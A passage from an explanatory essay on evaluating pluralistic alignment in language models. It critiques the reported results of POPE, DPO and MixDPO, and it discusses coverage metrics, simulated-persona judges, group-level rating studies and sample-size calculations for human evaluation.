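The paper's text sometimes contradicts these numbers. It describes Llama 3's drops on Amazon Movies, from 29.17 to 25.54 in helpfulness and from 57.71 to 48.38 in relevance, as increases. It gives POPE's estimated value for that case as 0.4321, which is the table's figure for Amazon Music. It also claims that POPE had the highest estimated value for all three models on music and video games, but on music, Qwen3's estimated value with POPE was lower than the untrained model's.

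The DPO results for Qwen3 and Phi-3.5 on Amazon Movies also seem to be swapped. Qwen3's scores after DPO for helpfulness, relevance and word variety closely resemble those of untrained Phi-3.5, and Phi-3.5's resemble those of untrained Qwen3. In every other case, DPO changed helpfulness by no more than 0.33 points. As printed, DPO beats POPE for Qwen3 by 10.6 points on relevance and 7.4 on Distinct-2. If we swap the scores back, POPE is ahead on all these measures for both models. DPO is also a weak baseline because it barely changed the models in the other cases.

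The estimated value rose in 11 of the 12 cases, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the models were trained to increase it. It rose by an average of 0.30 on Reddit, the kind of data the models trained on, and 0.05 on the other three datasets. Llama 3's estimated value on Reddit doubled while its helpfulness declined slightly.

OCEAN had a similar result. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, training raised the estimated value of all four models but lowered their accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points when they had the relevant context.

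Huang and colleagues also measured coverage on the four review datasets. They report that Llama 3 covered 15% to 20% more with POPE than with supervised fine-tuning, and 10% to 15% more than with DPO. Phi-3.5 covered 10% to 15% more with POPE than with either baseline. This comparison leaves out the untrained model, which beat both baselines in the controlled test.

None of these measures checks whether a response is true. In one example, Phi-3.5 reviews a box set of the sixth season of *SpongeBob SquarePants*. After POPE training, its response lists "Help Wanted", the pilot from the first season, as part of the set and includes a feature film as an episode. Huang and colleagues praise this response as more complete than the others.

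### Votes that don't identify groups

POPE's reward has no information about who voted, so it shares the limits of vote totals described earlier. It gives two reviews with equal totals the same usefulness even if separate groups supported them, and its importance weights don't correct for how many people saw each review.

Preference data can preserve disagreement without recording group membership. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) learn a distribution over several reward functions, each of which produces its own policy, without knowing who the annotators are. They use the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair. POPE's vote totals don't provide these shares, because the readers who voted for one review may never have compared it with the other.

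The entropy term doesn't fill this gap. It encourages the policy to spread its probability across texts, whether or not they differ in ways that people care about. The earlier log has 37 texts, with 18 versions of A, 18 of B and one of C. If all are equally useful and no other texts are possible, POPE's ideal policy produces each text equally often, so C appears less than 3% of the time. If C is the only response that a minority likes, adding more versions of A and B makes that minority worse off, even though the policy's entropy rises.

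### What a team could still use

POPE learns from every response in a set, while DPO on the best and worst responses leaves out those in between. Those responses matter for reviews because a minority's favourite may have a middling number of votes. POPE's objective also separates usefulness from diversity, so a team can see which of the two a change in the model affects.

A team could keep this structure and apply it to kinds of response. If $c$ is a kind and $\alpha > 0$ sets the importance of diversity, the objective becomes

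$$\max_\pi \sum_c \pi(c\mid x)\big[\eta(c) - \alpha\log\pi(c\mid x)\big].$$

In the example, A, B and C would each appear a third of the time, regardless of how many versions the log contains. The probabilities of the kinds add up to one, and the length of a response no longer distorts its weight. The team would still have to define the kinds and measure usefulness fairly. If it knows which group each reader belongs to, it can also calculate $\eta$ separately for each group.

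The POPE paper, first posted in September 2025, appears not to have been revised or independently replicated. Three of the POPE researchers have since worked on a different way to measure coverage. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) splits people's comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes. This comes closer to measuring opinions than comparing whole texts does. In this study, models covered fewer viewpoints when the user revealed their own belief.

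One peer reviewer objected that most of this work measures whether a viewpoint is present, not how common it is. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, asked for evidence that people would also consider higher-scoring answers more pluralistic.

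## Testing the finished model on its own responses

Missing responses and unstable importance weights limit estimates from reweighted logs. Having people judge the finished model's responses avoids both problems, but it costs money, so it helps to decide what to measure before recruiting anyone.

### A test procedure

1. Write down the claim: which form of pluralism the model is supposed to have, for which population and groups, and how large a difference between groups would matter.
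2. Choose prompts that the model didn't train on, including some for which the old log lacked responses that people might want.
3. Sample several responses to each prompt, using the settings that users will get.
4. Recruit people from each group and record who makes each judgment. Assign responses at random so that every group judges the same mix, and include responses from the previous model without saying which model wrote what.
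5. Report each group's result with its margin of error, and only then an average, along with the weights behind it.

Testing usually requires more than one response per prompt. If a model gives the kind of answer a minority prefers 20% of the time, that kind of answer will be absent from a set of five samples 33% of the time, and from a set of twenty about 1% of the time. Randomly assigning responses to raters separates differences in what raters prefer from differences in what they were shown, which are mixed together in PRISM's later turns.

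The order of reporting matters because an average over comparisons gives little weight to groups with few annotators. When Imai and colleagues tested a DPO-trained Llama model on held-out pairs from PRISM and Community Alignment, education groups with few annotators tended to have worse results than the average. Weighting every group equally gives small groups more influence on the average, but it doesn't replace reporting each group's results separately.

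### The range of viewpoints

For Overton pluralism, the question is how many reasonable views a single reply covers. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) put this question to 1,208 people, a sample representative of the US population. Participants rated how well answers from eight models to 60 questions represented their own views, and the researchers grouped people with similar opinions into clusters. If a question has $K$ clusters and $m_k$ is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that cluster $k$ gives a reply, the reply's coverage is

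$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[m_k \ge 4],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With average ratings of 4.5, 4.2 and 2.8 in three clusters, coverage is 2/3. The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical answer left more than half of the clusters feeling poorly represented.

Each cluster has equal weight in this measure, regardless of its size. But a cluster can count as covered even when some of its members rate the reply poorly. For example, if seven members give a reply 5 and three give it 2, the average is 4.1, which is high enough for the cluster to count as covered.

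A model can also easily get high coverage by listing every view imaginable, including false ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking that people support each view in a reply or consider it defensible. Suppose a reply about banning cars includes all three views from the earlier poll, plus a claim that exhaust fumes are harmless. Its coverage is 100%, but only three of its four views are defensible.

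A model can sound cautious and neutral and still leave out relevant views. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between coverage and political neutrality. A single coverage score also doesn't show which views are missing, as *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out. Two models can both score 0.4 even if one omits different views on different questions and the other always omits the same group's view. A team should therefore list the missing views and who holds them.

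Measures of wording can't replace any of this. Suppose a team samples three short replies about the car ban before and after training:

| Before training | After training |
| --- | --- |
| The city should ban cars. | The city should ban cars. |
| The city should ban cars. | Cars ought to leave downtown. |
| The city should allow cars. | Streets need fewer private vehicles. |

Each set has 12 pairs of adjacent words. Six are distinct before training and all 12 are afterwards. Distinct-2, the measure of word variety in the POPE experiments, therefore rises from 50% to 100%, but the number of viewpoints falls from two to one.

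Counting topics instead of words helps only partly. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with human ones. When prompted with personas, Gemini 2.5 mentioned 98% of the clusters of book aspects that human reviewers discussed, but it covered a considerably smaller share of their perspectives, which are the combinations of aspects that appear together in a review.

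### Requested perspectives and population shares

Showing that a model is steerable requires a separate success rate for each perspective that users can request. If 90% of replies written from a parent's perspective satisfy parents and 50% of those written from a shopkeeper's satisfy shopkeepers, the average of 70% understates success for parents and overstates it for shopkeepers.

The judges should hold the perspective themselves and also see the model's default reply. Suppose shopkeepers find the shopkeeper version faithful to their views 80% of the time and the default reply faithful 75% of the time. Steering has then added only 5 percentage points. It also helps to ask judges whether the reply represents their own view or only what people expect shopkeepers to think, since a stereotype can match that expectation.

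To test distributional pluralism, the team needs a survey of the named population. People sort the model's replies into the survey's answer categories, and the team calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions. Even if a model matched the 55/35/10 split on the car ban perfectly, sampling error would produce an average distance of about 0.13 with 20 replies and 0.05 with 100, using base-2 logarithms. A team should therefore compare its result with what a perfect model would get from the same number of replies.

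Many prompts have no natural answer categories. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model outputs directly with individual people's responses, so it doesn't need to define categories. This can reveal content missing from the model outputs that no survey designer thought to list.

### A margin on old pairs and a win rate on new responses

The evaluation of MixDPO, which learns how much preference strength varies, shows how two common tests can each leave out part of the question. For a pair in which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the preference margin is

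$$\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x).$$

Imai and colleagues averaged this margin over held-out human preference pairs for each demographic group in PRISM. With Pythia-2.8B, both versions of MixDPO had margins at least as large as DPO's in every group.

These judgments come from identified people, but other models wrote both responses, so the test is off-policy and doesn't show how often the model would write anything similar. The margin also depends on the scale of the model's log-probabilities. Margins of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33. Doubling them raises the average to 0.67, although the model still orders only two of the three pairs correctly. MixDPO adjusts how far training pushes log-probabilities apart, so some of its gain could come from scale. Reporting the share of pairs in each group that the model orders correctly would help rule this out.

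In the other test, which produced the win rates given earlier, GPT-4 Turbo judged new responses to 425 test prompts from each dataset. This tests what the model writes, but GPT-4 Turbo made every choice, so there are no results by group. Imai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such win rates correlate with human judgments, but a correlation with pooled judgments doesn't show that the judge represents any particular group. They acknowledge that they ran no human evaluation.

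The win rates are unstable. The paper reports different win rates for the same methods and settings in the main text and the appendix, without explaining why.

| Model, data and MixDPO version | DPO and MixDPO, main text | Difference | DPO and MixDPO, appendix | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, PRISM, gamma | 51.1%, 62.3% | +11.2 | 58.7%, 64.0% | +5.3 |
| Pythia, HH-RLHF, log-normal | 69.3%, 71.7% | +2.4 | 69.6%, 65.3% | −4.3 |
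| Llama, Community Alignment, log-normal | 70.7%, 70.8% | +0.1 | 60.6%, 69.0% | +8.4 |

The main text reports a gain of 11.2 points on PRISM, but the gain in the appendix is about half as large. On HH-RLHF, a different method does better in the appendix than in the main text. With 425 prompts, the margin of error for a single win rate is about 5 points. Repeating both training and evaluation several times would show how much of each difference is due to chance.

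### Simulated people as judges

If recruiting real people is too expensive, a team can ask a language model to judge responses in the role of different users. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) describe an influential early testbed for this in *PERSONA*. They built 1,586 fictional Americans from census records and added personality traits, values and habits. GPT-4 screened the profiles for inconsistencies and removed about 8.5% of them. The screening may have excluded some unusual but possible people, who matter in a test of pluralism.

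The prompts were 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 had classified as controversial. For each preference pair, GPT-4 answered a question without knowing the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona's values. The dataset labels the rewrite as the preferred response. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. This shows that GPT-4 is consistent with itself, but not that real people with those traits would agree.

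Castricato and colleagues also ran a check with 80 people, assigning four to each of 20 personas. Agreement between GPT-4's choices and theirs was mostly substantial, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.6 and 0.8. But the participants were also imitating the personas, so a participant and GPT-4 could agree because they share a stereotype of, for example, a conservative farmer, even if real conservative farmers would choose differently.

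Later research suggests this is a real risk. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison in which models prompted with a demographic identity gave answers closer to what outsiders expected of the group than to what its members said. It also reports that effects in simulated experiments correlate moderately to strongly with effects in human experiments, but are larger on average.

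Most of the recent evidence concerns survey answers, not judgments of model responses. In surveys, simulated people often come close to the population average but vary too little around it. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) finds that studies consistently report discrepancies by age, race, income and education. Some studies also find that the relationship between a trait and an answer has the wrong sign, according to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026). *Population Fidelity* (2026) notes that the groups a model favours vary arbitrarily by model and topic, so a fixed correction won't remove these errors.

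Models reproduce differences between groups better than they reproduce the answers of individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a comparison with 67,201 survey respondents in 74 countries, in which models reproduced most demographic trends but only about half of the cultural dimensions. It also cites 19 preregistered studies of digital twins, which are simulations of specific people based on detailed data about them. The twins' answers correlated with those people's answers at about 0.2 on average, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

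Even a good match should be compared with a simpler prediction, such as the most common answer in a person's demographic group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) observes that studies of simulated individuals usually omit this comparison. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which a statistical model that used no language model did as well as the best simulated respondents. The same paper reports that language models describe a group's distribution of opinions better than they simulate its members one by one.

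If simulated group members vary too little in their views, the model being tested looks better than it is. Suppose 70% of a group approves of a response. If every simulated member takes the majority's view, the response appears to satisfy the whole group. Running 10,000 simulations instead of 100 narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct this bias.

An automated judge may do better if it has evidence of a real person's view of the question. OvertonBench, built from the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, includes participants' written opinions. In the automated version, a judge predicts how well a reply would represent each participant. The researchers report that its scores closely match the human scores. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the benchmark to score models trained to cover more viewpoints. Such models may write differently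 from the eight in the original study, so the judge's accuracy needs to be checked again on their replies.

The team should run that check separately for each group. Suppose an automated judge predicts that 70% of a large set of responses would satisfy group 2. Members of the group judge a random 200 of those responses and approve of 58%, while the automated judge predicted 72% for the same 200. The team can subtract this 14-point error from 70%, which gives an estimated approval of 56%. This is a doubly robust estimate in which the automated judge supplies the predictions and all the weights are 1, because the responses come from the target policy. The 200 human judgments determine most of the margin of error.

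### Ratings from the US and Germany

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how group differences in ratings carry over into training, and why the choice of final judge matters. The 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

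An uncensored version of Wizard-Vicuna-7B generated the responses to gender-related prompts. To vary the responses, Ali and colleagues told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to promote equality. They also collected answers without these instructions. People from all groups rated responses from the same pool of 1,761. Raters gave different scores to the same response in about 85% of cases.

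The paper describes men as rating responses 18% less toxic than women did. This figure is an odds ratio of 0.82, not an 18% difference in ratings. If 50% of women called a response toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 would imply about 45% of men. For emotional awareness, the odds ratios were 1.44 for Black participants compared with White ones and 1.27 for conservatives compared with liberals. Starting from 50%, these imply about 59% and 56%. (The abstract gives the conservative difference as 27.9%, which is the figure for sensitivity. The one for emotional awareness is 27.1%.)

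Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, varying whose ratings they used, the rating scale, how they handled disagreement, and the training algorithm. The algorithm was either DPO or GRPO, which trains on responses sampled from the current model. Negative numbers for toxicity mean less toxic responses, and they describe an effect of 0.05 as 5 percentage points.

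| What varied | Measure | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal instead of conservative ratings | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black ratings | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male ratings | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five, three or two points on the scale | Toxicity, compared with no fine-tuning | −0.242, −0.225, −0.198 |
| All ratings kept | Toxicity, compared with no fine-tuning | −0.242 |
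| Ratings averaged | Toxicity, compared with no fine-tuning | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | Toxicity, compared with no fine-tuning | −0.158 |
| First rater only | Toxicity, compared with no fine-tuning | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which raters agreed | Toxicity, compared with no fine-tuning | −0.039 |
| DPO or GRPO, training for both qualities | Toxicity, compared with no fine-tuning | −0.159, −0.020 |
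| DPO or GRPO, training for both qualities | Emotional awareness, compared with no fine-tuning | +0.084, +0.029 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity 53% more than a majority vote does. But the comparison also changes the amount of data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings in all and only about 260 responses on which everyone agreed. Averaging leaves one score per response and no record of who disagreed, yet it reduced toxicity nearly as much as keeping every rating. So the benefit may come mostly from recording how toxic raters found each response, which a majority vote discards.

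GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models' responses, and two experts checked 50 of them, with 85% agreement. The groups that supplied the ratings never judged these responses. On emotional awareness, models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower than those trained on White participants' ratings, but Black participants might have preferred the responses that GPT-4o-mini scored low. To find out, Ali and colleagues would have had to show the responses to people from both groups.

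Even then, a group's average would not describe all its members. Within the groups, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also turned off random sampling during the evaluation, so each model always gave the same response to a given prompt. This makes the scores reproducible, but they can't show how often a model would give each kind of answer in normal use.

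### How many people to ask

Suppose $n$ people in each of two groups judge one response each, with approval rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

When approval is near 50% in both groups, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 14 percentage points with 100 people per group and about 5 points with 800. An 8-point difference, such as 55% approval in one group and 47% in the other, is well within the margin of error with 100 people per group but outside it with 800.

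With 800 people per group and a margin of error of 5 points, a true 5-point difference would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time, because chance could make the observed difference smaller. Raising this to 80% takes nearly 1,600 people per group.

The team may also want to know whether the new model helped one group more than the other. This comparison uses four approval rates, one for each model in each group. With 100 separate judgments behind each rate, the margin of error for the comparison is about 20 percentage points. Having the same people judge both models can reduce it, because how generous or strict each person is then largely cancels out.

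These calculations assume independent ratings. Asking 100 people to judge eight responses each produces 800 ratings, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If their correlation is $\rho$ and each person makes $m$ ratings, the number of ratings is worth only

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n = 100$, $m = 8$ and $\rho = 0.2$, this is about 333 per group, and the margin of error is nearly 8 points instead of 5. Ratings of the same response or prompt are also related. Having 800 people judge answers to a single question can give a precise result for that question, but it can't show how the model treats each group on others.
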